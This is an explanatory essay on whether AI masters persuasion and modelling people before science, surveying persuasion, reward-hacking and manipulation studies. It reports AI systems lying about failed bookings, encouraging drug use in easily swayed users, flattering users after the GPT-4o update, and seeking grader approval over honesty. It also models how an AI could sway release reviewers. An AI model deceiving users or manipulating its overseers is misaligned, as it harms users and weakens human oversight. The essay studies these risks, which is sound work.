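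In October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion "well before" it became superhuman at general intelligence (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). This is the best-known prediction of its kind, and a copy of the post in *Super-persuasive AI* shows 3.7 million views. Two years later, Altman explained in an interview why accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than an intentional takeover (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*).

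Altman's prediction is easier to satisfy than the hypothesis. General intelligence presumably includes persuasion, so AI can't be superhuman at all of it before it is superhuman at persuasion. The prediction could be wrong only if superhuman persuasion didn't come "well before" superhuman general intelligence. If AI surpassed everyone at science in 2027, at persuasion in 2029 and at everything else in 2035, Altman would be right but the hypothesis would be false.

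### Reasons to expect social skill early

Much of the text that language models learn to predict is people reacting to each other. A model can better predict the reply to an angry email if it can tell what the writer is angry about.

Developers then train the model on human approval. People compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to give each reply a score *r* that predicts these choices:

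$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Here σ again turns a number into a probability: if A scores one point more than B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 73 per cent of the time. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher, in effect training it on a model of what people like. A confident tone or a little flattery could make a reply both more likeable and more persuasive, though these are different qualities.

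A company that already has millions of users can also give its AI practice on real people at little expense. For example, a user might write that they oppose a policy but are open to changing their mind, then write twenty minutes later that the chatbot has convinced them. The company could search its records for such conversations and train on them. Hackenburg and Tappin did something similar when they trained software on past conversations to pick the most persuasive reply. They expect the persuasive power of near-future AI to come largely from extra training and prompting.

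Human experts may also be fairly easy to overtake at persuasion. The elite debaters studied by Hackenburg and colleagues were less than twice as persuasive as people recruited at random, whereas most people couldn't read the theorems that a professional mathematician can prove. Once an AI system persuades as well as an ordinary person, it doesn't have to improve much more to pass the best. This may be why studies found AI and humans roughly equal in 2025 and AI clearly ahead in 2026.

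Primate evolution offers an analogy. Nicholas Humphrey argued in *The Social Function of Intellect* (1976) that primates became intelligent mainly to deal with one another, because an animal living in a group has to anticipate rivals and keep allies. According to this *social-intelligence hypothesis*, skill with tools and abstract ideas came later, as a by-product. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar added evidence that primates in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain.

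Evolution did not select primates for skill at mathematics, but AI companies choose what to reward, and they reward mathematics and programming heavily. Language models learn from the writing of people who already had both social and technical skills, so they don't need to develop one before the other. Biologists also dispute the theory that living in groups drove the growth of primate brains. *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) found that diet predicts a species' brain size better than its social life does.

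### Reasons to expect it late

It is hard to learn from attempts at persuasion because the results are so noisy. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new chatbot moves opinions one point further than the old one on a 100-point scale, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, it needs about

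$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 20^2}{1^2} \approx 6{,}300$$

conversations with each version. At 14 minutes per conversation, the comparison would take up about 2,900 hours of people's time.

A company with a hundred million conversations a day gets that many in under a minute, but its users don't rate their opinions before and after each chat. The company can see whether they kept typing or clicked on a link, which may have little to do with what they now believe. It would also have to wait months to learn whether any change of opinion lasted. Training on simulated listeners would be faster, but the model might learn to persuade only simulated people.

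Mathematics has none of these problems. A program can check every step of a proof written in the computer language Lean and get the same result each time. Reinforcement learning works best with this kind of feedback. A model can attempt a problem thousands of times, and training can reinforce the attempts that succeed. Much software work also gives clear feedback, since code passes or fails its tests, and an attempt to break into a computer works or doesn't.

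### When did AI catch up?

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar question about fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026), which is about a century of work if every agent ran throughout. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long a basic logic problem must take to solve (Fortnow, 2026, *The Exponential Time Refutation*). An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) briefly mentions the news of a Lean proof made with Claude.

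Progress in forecasting has been fast too. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compared a team of the ten best AI systems with a team of ten professionals on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Ben Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In spring 2025, they had led by 20 points.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a software security test, but includes no human group for comparison. The table combines these results with those on persuasion and theory of mind. The dates show when the results appeared or the tests took place, so some abilities may be older.

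| Ability | Human group | Result for AI | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested-belief questions | UK adults | About equal | January 2024 |
| Short written arguments | People writing for a study | About equal | 2024 |
| Typed political conversations | Elite debaters, professional canvassers | Ahead | June 2026 |
| Eliciting hidden mental states | Ordinary people | Behind (o3) | 2026 |
| Forecasting | Ten professional forecasters | About equal | Summer 2026 |
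| Mathematics | Professional mathematicians, on a famous open problem | Ahead | September 2026 |
| Software security | None | Full marks on one test | September 2026 |

In the table, AI beat expert persuaders three months before it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which fits the hypothesis, but the two achievements met very different standards. AI beat the debaters by shifting strangers' views a few points further than they did in a quarter of an hour, whereas mathematicians had failed to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in the 26 years since the prize was announced. An equivalent feat of persuasion might be to end a conflict that generations of diplomats had failed to resolve, and no AI system has done anything like that.

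Two other rows are weak evidence about the order. Many of the nested-belief questions allowed shortcuts, so the early date doesn't show much about skill with real people. The result for hidden mental states comes from o3's games against the bot in MindGames, and newer models may do better.

### Predicting what experts will prefer

Someone who wants to influence an expert has to anticipate that expert's judgements, and AI models seem surprisingly bad at this in at least one field. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each set from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed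 by at least two points.

Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time. With 92 pairs, guessing could produce scores from about 40 to 60 per cent. Almost all the models scored within that range, and Fable 5's result is borderline. Sarah Wang (2026) repeated the test in November with newer models and found no improvement. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

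The comparison favours the humans, because they had discussed the proposals and the models had not. Before the discussions, the researchers' own agreement was only 53 per cent. In an online exchange about *TASTE*, a member of the team accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Fable 5 also did better, at 69 per cent, when the two proposals answered different research questions. When the proposals answered the same question, models may have given too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

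A low score is also hard to interpret, because the only right answers on the test are the researchers' preferences. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. This matters less for the arrival-order hypothesis, because a system that really understood these researchers should be able to predict their preferences even if it thought they were mistaken.

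*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested a similar ability on a larger scale. Six models read research published up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models often anticipated the broad directions but did much worse on the concrete approaches. Similarly, language models predict the average response of a group of people better than what one person will do.

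### Checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, suggest a different explanation for which abilities arrive first. They see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think most tests of whether it can automate AI research measure only the verifiable part of that work.

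Their argument relies partly on *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a 2026 study that gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. One recurring problem was that the agents misjudged what would be good enough to publish. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may judge rival answers to their own questions harshly, but the gap between the agents' engineering and their research is striking.

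AI does much better when someone else chooses the question and an experiment can settle it. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, which is unrelated to TASTE despite the name, had models design a series of experiments on eight AI research problems while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The main measure was

$$\text{multiplier} = \frac{\text{computing the best expert needed}}{\text{computing the model needed}}$$

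for the same final score. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. If the expert had used 40 hours on a processor, the model would have needed about 17. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the models' final scores show no such acceleration, so the apparent speed-up depends on the measure.

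Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but they mostly failed to choose better questions. A study design is harder to check than a proof, so the boundary between what AI does well and badly is less sharp than "chasm" implies. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, make part of research judgement checkable by asking which of two ideas will do better on a set of benchmarks, a question that an experiment can answer.

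Owen (2026) concludes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that early evidence suggests AI can't yet automate AI research as a whole. That could change soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. This is the opposite of what the arrival-order hypothesis would predict. Mowshowitz adds that the model seems very good at producing output that AI graders score highly, which would make sense if its training relied heavily on those scores. This is one commentator's impression, but Altman also said at the launch that OpenAI had more work to do on making the new models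 "nice to work with".

### How good is AI at persuasion in general?

Conversations with strangers are only a small part of influencing people. In an October 2026 piece for the research organisation Forethought, Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, winning mass audiences and inventing ideologies. Linch sets out four levels of ability: the median person, the median professional (such as a salesperson or diplomat at work), the best humans and superhuman. Linch's best guess is that AI is currently between the median person and the median professional.

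This estimate is lower than the experiments suggest because Linch gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved in the world. Some evidence supports a higher estimate. ChangeMyView is an online forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments written by GPT-4o, it ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers from Zurich then secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum, and these ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing minds.

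The secret accounts also lied, with one posing as a trauma counsellor and another as a rape victim. Linch thinks this made the experiment more realistic in one respect, because anyone using AI to manipulate people would probably lie too. Laboratory studies may therefore underestimate what existing models can do. But the two percentiles measure different things, since contractors rated the quality of the arguments in one case and forum users reported changing their minds in the other. People on ChangeMyView have also asked for someone to change their mind.

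Linch's estimate is a judgement based on scattered evidence, and another reasonable person could put AI a level higher. Linch thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or hacking, so some of AI's apparent weakness with people could be a weakness in the tests. Poor tests are unlikely to explain all of it, because an AI system that could do a top diplomat's job would be very valuable, and companies would have a strong reason to demonstrate it.

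### Which version of the hypothesis survives?

The general claim that AI becomes skilled with people before it becomes skilled at science already fails if mathematics counts as science. AI has solved problems that the best mathematicians could not, while its broader skill with people may still be below that of an average professional. A defender could reply that mathematics is unusual and that most science depends on open-ended work, which AI still does badly. AI did pass skilled humans at changing opinions in short typed conversations before it could carry out open-ended research by itself, so a narrower version of the claim holds. Altman's prediction could also come true, since AI is not yet superhuman at everything.

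How quickly and reliably someone can check the result of a task seems to be a better guide to when AI will learn it than whether the task involves people. If so, AI should improve early at kinds of influence whose results a company can count. For example, a phone company knows by the evening how many customers its chatbot has signed up, so it can train the chatbot on those results. Winning a minister's trust over several years gives far less feedback, so an AI system would probably learn it later. It might also learn this indirectly, if general reasoning ability turns out to carry over to dealing with people without much practice.

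## What would turn knowledge of people into a serious danger?

An AI system's knowledge of people becomes a much more serious danger when the system also has an aim that conflicts with their interests and a way to cause large-scale harm by influencing them. A phone company that trains its chatbot by rewarding it for signing up customers gives it practice at influencing people and, in effect, a reason to do it, but the worst result for most customers is an expensive contract.

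The aim is easiest to recognise when it belongs to the operator. Scam bosses want their victims' money, and political campaigners want votes. They know what they are trying to do, and the law can sometimes stop them. Training can also give an AI system a harmful aim that nobody chose.

### Learning to pick out people who are easily swayed

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, and repeated three steps:

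1. The model talked with simulated users, played by other language models.
2. The simulated users rated the conversations, much as real users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
3. Training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error. Users gave low ratings when they heard about the error, but they couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead. In another, users discussed their problems as they might with a therapist, and the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence if the user seemed to want encouragement.

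At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour, which is unrealistic for the therapy conversations. The researchers then made only 2 per cent of users easily swayed, while the other 98 per cent rewarded sensible advice. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2 per cent and still treated everyone else appropriately.

Simple arithmetic shows why recognising these users matters. Suppose each user approves of exactly one kind of reply. A model that gives everyone sensible advice pleases 98 per cent of users, and one that gives everyone harmful encouragement pleases 2 per cent. If the model can tell users apart, it can please them all. Compared with giving everyone sensible advice, its approval rate changes by

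$$0.02\,s - 0.98\,f$$

where *s* is the share of easily swayed users it recognises and *f* is the share of ordinary users it mistakes for them. Even if it recognises every easily swayed user, targeting them pays only if it misjudges fewer than one ordinary user in 49.

That is a demanding standard, and models that rate people's personalities from interviews fall far short of it. The simulated users were easier to read because their background descriptions hinted at whether they were gullible or independent, though the result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. But some real users are just as easy to read. Someone who asks a chatbot to agree that one drink won't hurt reveals more about what they want to hear than a personality test would.

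Targeting also makes the harm harder to find. An auditor who reads 100 conversations chosen at random has a 13 per cent chance of seeing none from the 2 per cent of users who are easily swayed. Standard tests did worse, because after training in which 2 per cent of users were easily swayed, the model scored no differently than before on public tests for toxic language and *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter and agree with people.

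Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75 per cent of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the public tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. With this filter, the model in the booking setting stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

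When the researchers let the model reason privately before replying, its written reasoning was no more help, because it almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

These experiments involved no real users, and the largest model tested was small by current standards. They show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation under favourable conditions, but they don't show how often it would happen in a commercial product.

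### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, real users' ratings contributed to a similar but less selective problem. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

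The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment separating the effects of the changes. The episode is therefore weaker evidence about the cause than the work by Williams and colleagues, but much better evidence that the problem can reach real people.

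OpenAI's pre-release tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released it anyway. User ratings were a poor safeguard because training had made the model better at earning them.

The update's flattery was obvious enough that OpenAI recognised the problem within two days. An update that flattered only the most receptive users could have lasted much longer. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had flattered only 2 per cent of them, it would have affected ten million people, and the other 490 million would have seen nothing wrong.

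### Models that learn what their grader wants

Besides using feedback from user ratings, AI companies train models on programming and other tasks that an automated *grader* scores. A model could learn to do these tasks as its developers intend, or it could learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark and his co-authors call the second tendency *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because both kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

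Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other on documents that reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a programming task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often the copies broke it.

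| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing (%) | Grader rewards honesty (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The late version was already breaking its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it learned anything from the documents, so the striking result is the drop to 9 per cent. It could be very honest, but that depended on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even when its developers supposedly wanted the opposite.

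On 14 programming tests, later versions also sided more with the grader over users or developers about coding style. Their choices between users and developers changed much less, so they hadn't simply become more responsive to any documents they trained on.

The versions tested had not had safety training, unlike the o3 that OpenAI released. The effect may also be specific to certain models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it.

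A program that grades code is also very different from a person. The results don't show that a model would use a detailed understanding of its human overseers against them. But a human reviewer has a similar role to the grading program, since their approval can decide whether a model's behaviour survives the next round of training. Knowledge about the reviewer would be useful to a model that had learned to look for whatever earns approval.

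### How training can spread a trait that nobody rewards

Training can make a trait more common even if the grader ignores it, as long as the trait tends to occur in replies that score well. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a simple simulation. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but some actions also had an irrelevant trait. The trait spread when it was more common among good actions and declined when it was more common among bad ones.

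The *Price equation*, which biologists use to describe natural selection, predicted these changes. In its simplest form, it is

$$\Delta \bar{T} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, T)$$

Here *T* is 1 if a reply has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the factor by which training changes how often that reply occurs, with an average of 1. The covariance measures how much the two vary together. Suppose half of a chatbot's replies are flattering, and a round of training multiplies their frequency by 1.1 and that of the others by 0.9. The covariance is 0.05, so the flattering share rises from 50 to 55 per cent. If no reply is ever flattering, training has no flattering replies to select, so flattery can't spread.

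People have mostly debated such training pressures in general terms, but in December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues published Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that describes them quantitatively. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) says the aim is to identify the pressures that make harmful traits more common, so that developers can deal with the cause.

Training on varied tasks may push a model toward reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader wants. A model trained on a single task can succeed by learning a trick for that task. Across a thousand different tasks, it gets little practice with each trick, but reward-seeking can help with all of them. *Physics of RL* explores this with a mathematical toy model, in which enough variety in training made reward-seeking dominant even when it started out very rare. Whether this happens in real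 models is an open question, but companies have good reasons to train on varied tasks anyway.

The same processes can spread good traits. Researchers at OpenAI report that training models on realistic scenarios that reward beneficial behaviour improved them on dozens of tests, including in areas the training hadn't covered. The improvements persisted when people tried to undo them. Training may therefore produce a model whose aims are better or worse than those its developers could have specified case by case.

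### From influence to large-scale harm

A system with a harmful aim does limited damage if it can influence only a few people in minor ways. At least three routes lead to greater damage, and they depend on knowledge of people to different degrees.

The most familiar danger is shifting mass opinion. In Kalla's study, eight weeks of secret persuasion by a chatbot moved people by the equivalent of about one percentage point on a policy question. If a chatbot had the same effect on votes, and 40 per cent of a country's ten million voters used it, about 40,000 people would switch sides, changing the margin between two candidates by 80,000 votes. Such persuasion wouldn't require much knowledge of individuals, but it would leave evidence in millions of conversations, where employees, researchers or journalists might notice it.

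Dependence on AI could build up more slowly. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o episode was how many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Someone who consults a chatbot about their marriage, health and money for ten years gives it an unusually complete record of their life. They may also stop asking other people, including friends who would have told them when the chatbot was wrong. By then, switching to a competitor would mean giving up advice based on that record.

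There is little evidence that current training methods teach models to create dependence deliberately. Williams and colleagues tried rewarding a model for success over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two steps. Dependence could still arise without a long-term plan if the replies that please people in the moment also keep them coming back.

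The remaining route is to influence the few people who decide how an AI system is trained, audited or released. Influencing them successfully could remove the checks that would otherwise limit the system. Knowledge of particular people would be much more valuable here than in an election, because there are few of them and each has a real say in the decision.

### Winning over five reviewers

Suppose five reviewers vote on whether to release a new model, and the model has a probability *p* of winning over each of them when it shouldn't. If the reviewers decide independently, the probability that it wins a majority is

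$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

The formula adds the chances of winning exactly three, four and five votes. The table shows the results for two made-up values of *p*, and for the case where the reviewers always vote the same way.

| Chance of winning each reviewer | Majority, independent | All five, independent | Majority or all five, always voting alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.03% | 20% |
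| 35% | 24% | 0.5% | 35% |

If a model's chance of persuading each member of a committee rises modestly, from 20 to 35 per cent, it becomes four times as likely to win the committee's vote. A wider modelling gap could therefore change a committee's decision more than its effect on any one member suggests.

The low figures depend on the reviewers being independent, and real reviewers often aren't. They may read the same summary, trust the same colleague or consult the same AI system. A misleading summary could deceive all of them at once. In the extreme case, where reviewers always agree, requiring a unanimous vote of five offers no more protection than relying on one.

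When the reviewers discuss a decision, one who finds a serious fault can persuade the other four, which makes a bad decision less likely than the formula implies. But a confident reviewer whom the model has won over can make a bad decision more likely. Having the reviewers write down their judgements before they talk would preserve some independence while keeping the benefits of discussion.

The risk also grows with the number of attempts. If each vote has a 6 per cent chance of approving a bad release, a developer that holds ten has about a 45 per cent chance of at least one. This assumes that nobody learns from the failed attempts. If a reviewer noticed a model trying to manipulate the vote, the next committee would presumably be much harder to fool.

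Nobody has measured *p* for real reviewers, and current models may not be very good at predicting them. In the TASTE study, even the best model was only a little better than chance at predicting which proposals AI safety researchers would prefer. But knowing what reviewers usually check may be enough to get a model through a review, even if it can't predict their taste in general. Training gives models a lot of practice at finding out what a grader checks.

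### Why a helpful system needs to understand people

An AI system that understood nothing about people might be safer in some ways, but it would be a poor assistant. Ward points out that ordinary communication relies on theory of mind. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, a speaker who means something intends the listener to recognise what the speaker is trying to achieve. When someone says "it's cold in here" to a person standing next to an open window, the listener has to work out that this is a request to close it.

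Respecting people's wishes takes the same skill. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to find a restaurant for Friday, and has mentioned that her father recently started using a wheelchair and hates a fuss. A good assistant would check that the restaurant has step-free access without telling the staff that a disabled guest is coming. A system that couldn't consider how her father would feel would probably spoil the evening, even if it followed her instructions.

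Understanding people can also protect them. In the therapy conversations, the model used signs of gullibility to decide whom to encourage in harmful behaviour. A careful adviser would use the same signs to decide who needed a clearer warning. Removing the model's ability to notice these signs would prevent this targeting, but it would also prevent the model from identifying people who need clearer warnings.

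Some of this ability may be a by-product of making models helpful. Ward cites research by van Duijn and colleagues, who found that training language models to follow instructions improved their results on theory-of-mind tests. They suggest that this training rewards cooperative communication, which considers what the other person knows. If they are right, developers can't easily make models helpful without also making them better at theory of mind.

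### Could AI do without models of people?

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that researchers should put more effort into AI systems that don't model people. They used "human model" to mean anything that represents human preferences, judgement or behaviour, such as a system trained to predict whether people will approve of an outcome.

Their main reason concerns auditing. Suppose experts check an advanced AI system's design for a new city's transport network. If the system knows about transport but nothing about the experts, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it has also learned what experts approve of, it may have produced a design that they will approve but that doesn't suit the city.

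As a hypothetical example, suppose half of the system's designs are good, and the experts approve 90 per cent of the good ones. If they also approve 20 per cent of the bad ones, then 82 per cent of approved designs are good. If the system has learned to make bad designs look convincing and the experts approve 80 per cent of them, the figure falls to 53 per cent. That is barely better than the 50 per cent expected from choosing designs at random, even though the experts are as skilled as before.

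Kumar and Garrabrant also worried about mistakes in building the system. A fault that might make a puzzle-solving system solve the wrong puzzles could be much worse in a system with a detailed model of human values. For example, a misplaced minus sign could make it pursue whatever people most want to avoid. They also thought that accurately modelling people is so close to manipulating them that a minor error could turn one into the other.

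Two of their other concerns are more speculative. If a system cares about human values, someone could try to control it by threatening what it values. And a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer.

They acknowledged that the approach has drawbacks. It is hard to tell a system what people want if it has no model of this, because explicit instructions nearly always leave something out. Even an abstract puzzle contains a little information about the people who designed it. A system that could only prove theorems might be safe, but it isn't obvious how that would lead to a better future. They did not consider their case decisive and asked for more research on the approach, which they thought others had neglected.

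A system can also learn about people from the corrections they make when they inspect its reasoning. Keeping it ignorant of people might therefore mean giving up some of the supervision that would make it safer.

The full proposal is no longer realistic for today's leading models, because they learn from human writing, which is full of people's beliefs, motives and weaknesses. Kumar and Garrabrant gave human text as an example of training data likely to produce human models. Removing the knowledge afterwards also looks unpromising, since most of the methods tested for making models unlearn hacking seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A system trained only in artificial environments might avoid the problem, but it would have to compete with models that understand ordinary requests.

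Some of the proposal's benefits are still available. A program that checks mathematical proofs is an independent auditor in the sense Kumar and Garrabrant wanted, because even detailed knowledge of what convinces mathematicians won't help a model get a false proof past it. Developers could use such checks wherever a task allows them and save human judgement for the rest.

Developers can also limit what a model knows about the people who judge it. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are harder to target than users, because the model usually has no information about the individual rater. It can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Safety reviewers of the most advanced models are harder to protect, since many have published their views for years and the models may have trained on their writing. A company could still avoid telling a model who is reviewing it and keep the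 reviewers' comments out of its later training data.

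## Which evaluations would show the gap opening early?

Developers already test whether their models can manipulate people, and since August 2026 the European Union has been able to fine them for failing to address the risk. These tests measure how far a model can influence people, but not how well people can predict the model or whether its influence comes from understanding them. Measuring both sides of the modelling gap would be fairly easy. It is much harder to detect small changes in persuasion, or to get reliable results from a model that recognises a test.

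### A manipulation test with 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran one of the most thorough tests so far. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies that covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Each participant gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 and then learned more about the topic in one of three ways:

- The *control group* read cards that favoured one side.
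- The *goal-only group* chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of arguing for one side and instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.
- The *manipulation group* chatted with Gemini when it had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques.

Participants then gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it. In the health studies, they compared two food supplements and could give up part of their bonus for a trial of the one they preferred. In the finance studies, they could invest a bonus in the strategy they had chosen, and in the policy studies they could sign a petition or donate to a campaign. The researchers explained afterwards that the supplements, funds and campaign groups were fictitious.

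To measure efficacy, the team compared each chat group with the control group using an *odds ratio*:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_{\text{chat}}/(1-p_{\text{chat}})}{p_{\text{cards}}/(1-p_{\text{cards}})}$$

Here *p* is the share of a group that took the action Gemini or the cards promoted. If 33 per cent signed a petition after chatting with Gemini and 20 per cent after reading the cards, the odds ratio would be about 2. A ratio of 1 would mean Gemini and the cards were equally effective.

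The table shows which chat groups did significantly better than the control group.

| | Strengthened an opinion | Reversed an opinion | Agreed to a further step | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both | Both | Both | Neither |
| Finance | Both | Both | Neither | Both |
| Health | Neither | Manipulation group only | Neither | Neither |

The further step was signing a petition in the policy studies and consulting an adviser in the others.

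A language model measured propensity by searching Gemini's replies in the policy studies for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies when Gemini was told to use them and in 8.8 per cent when Gemini was given only the hidden goal. Even at the lower rate, 37 per cent of five-reply conversations would contain at least one technique if the techniques were spread at random. They probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the true share lower.

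In those policy studies, Gemini used manipulative techniques more than three times as often in one chat group as in the other, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or acted.

Gemini was less likely to persuade people in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged a group of people or made the person doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the team did not adjust them for the number of comparisons. Gemini may have appealed to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting, in which case the resistance would explain both the appeals and their failure.

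A developer therefore can't estimate a model's influence by counting manipulative phrases. But the efficacy results include every change of mind, even those that good arguments produced. Someone who understood the two investment funds better after talking to Gemini could have had a sound reason to move their money. A rise in efficacy would show that a model had become more influential, but not necessarily more manipulative.

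The results also varied by place and subject. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Gemini's results in health may have been weak partly because the control group's cards were unusually convincing on that subject, or because safeguards made Gemini repetitive on medical topics. A developer that tested only British people on politics could easily misjudge what its model would do in other countries or on other subjects.

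### Do manipulative models manipulate everywhere?

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) found no sign that some models are simply more manipulative than others. If some were, one good test would be enough, which would save developers a lot of work. The researchers put six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, through 13,590 scenarios in six tasks. They varied the model's instructions, its incentives, and how much it needed to manipulate to succeed.

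| Task | What counted as manipulation | What affected it most |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Overstating a private valuation by more than 10% | Penalty for misstating |
| Debate | Moving jurors towards a false claim | Jurors' initial beliefs |
| Village commons | Keeping tokens instead of sharing them | Instructions |
| Sales | Giving a buyer false or misleading answers | Quality of the product |
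| Committee | Overrating a favoured candidate | Quality of the candidates |
| Email inbox | Hiding messages on a certain topic from the user | Instructions |

For each of the first five tasks, the researchers ranked the models by how much they manipulated when their instructions allowed it. They then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which for six models is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{35}$$

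where *d* is the difference between a model's positions in two rankings. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly opposite ones give −1. The average over the ten pairs of tasks was 0.055, and four pairs had negative correlations. The most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative in sales.

With only six models, no single correlation means much, but a strong general tendency to manipulate would probably have produced a much higher average correlation. A better objection is that the tasks measured different things. Keeping tokens is selfish but not obviously manipulative, and moving jurors towards a false claim requires skill as well as willingness. The rankings might agree more if every task measured the same behaviour, such as lying to a customer. The other parties were language models or scripts, so the study provides no direct evidence about influence on people.

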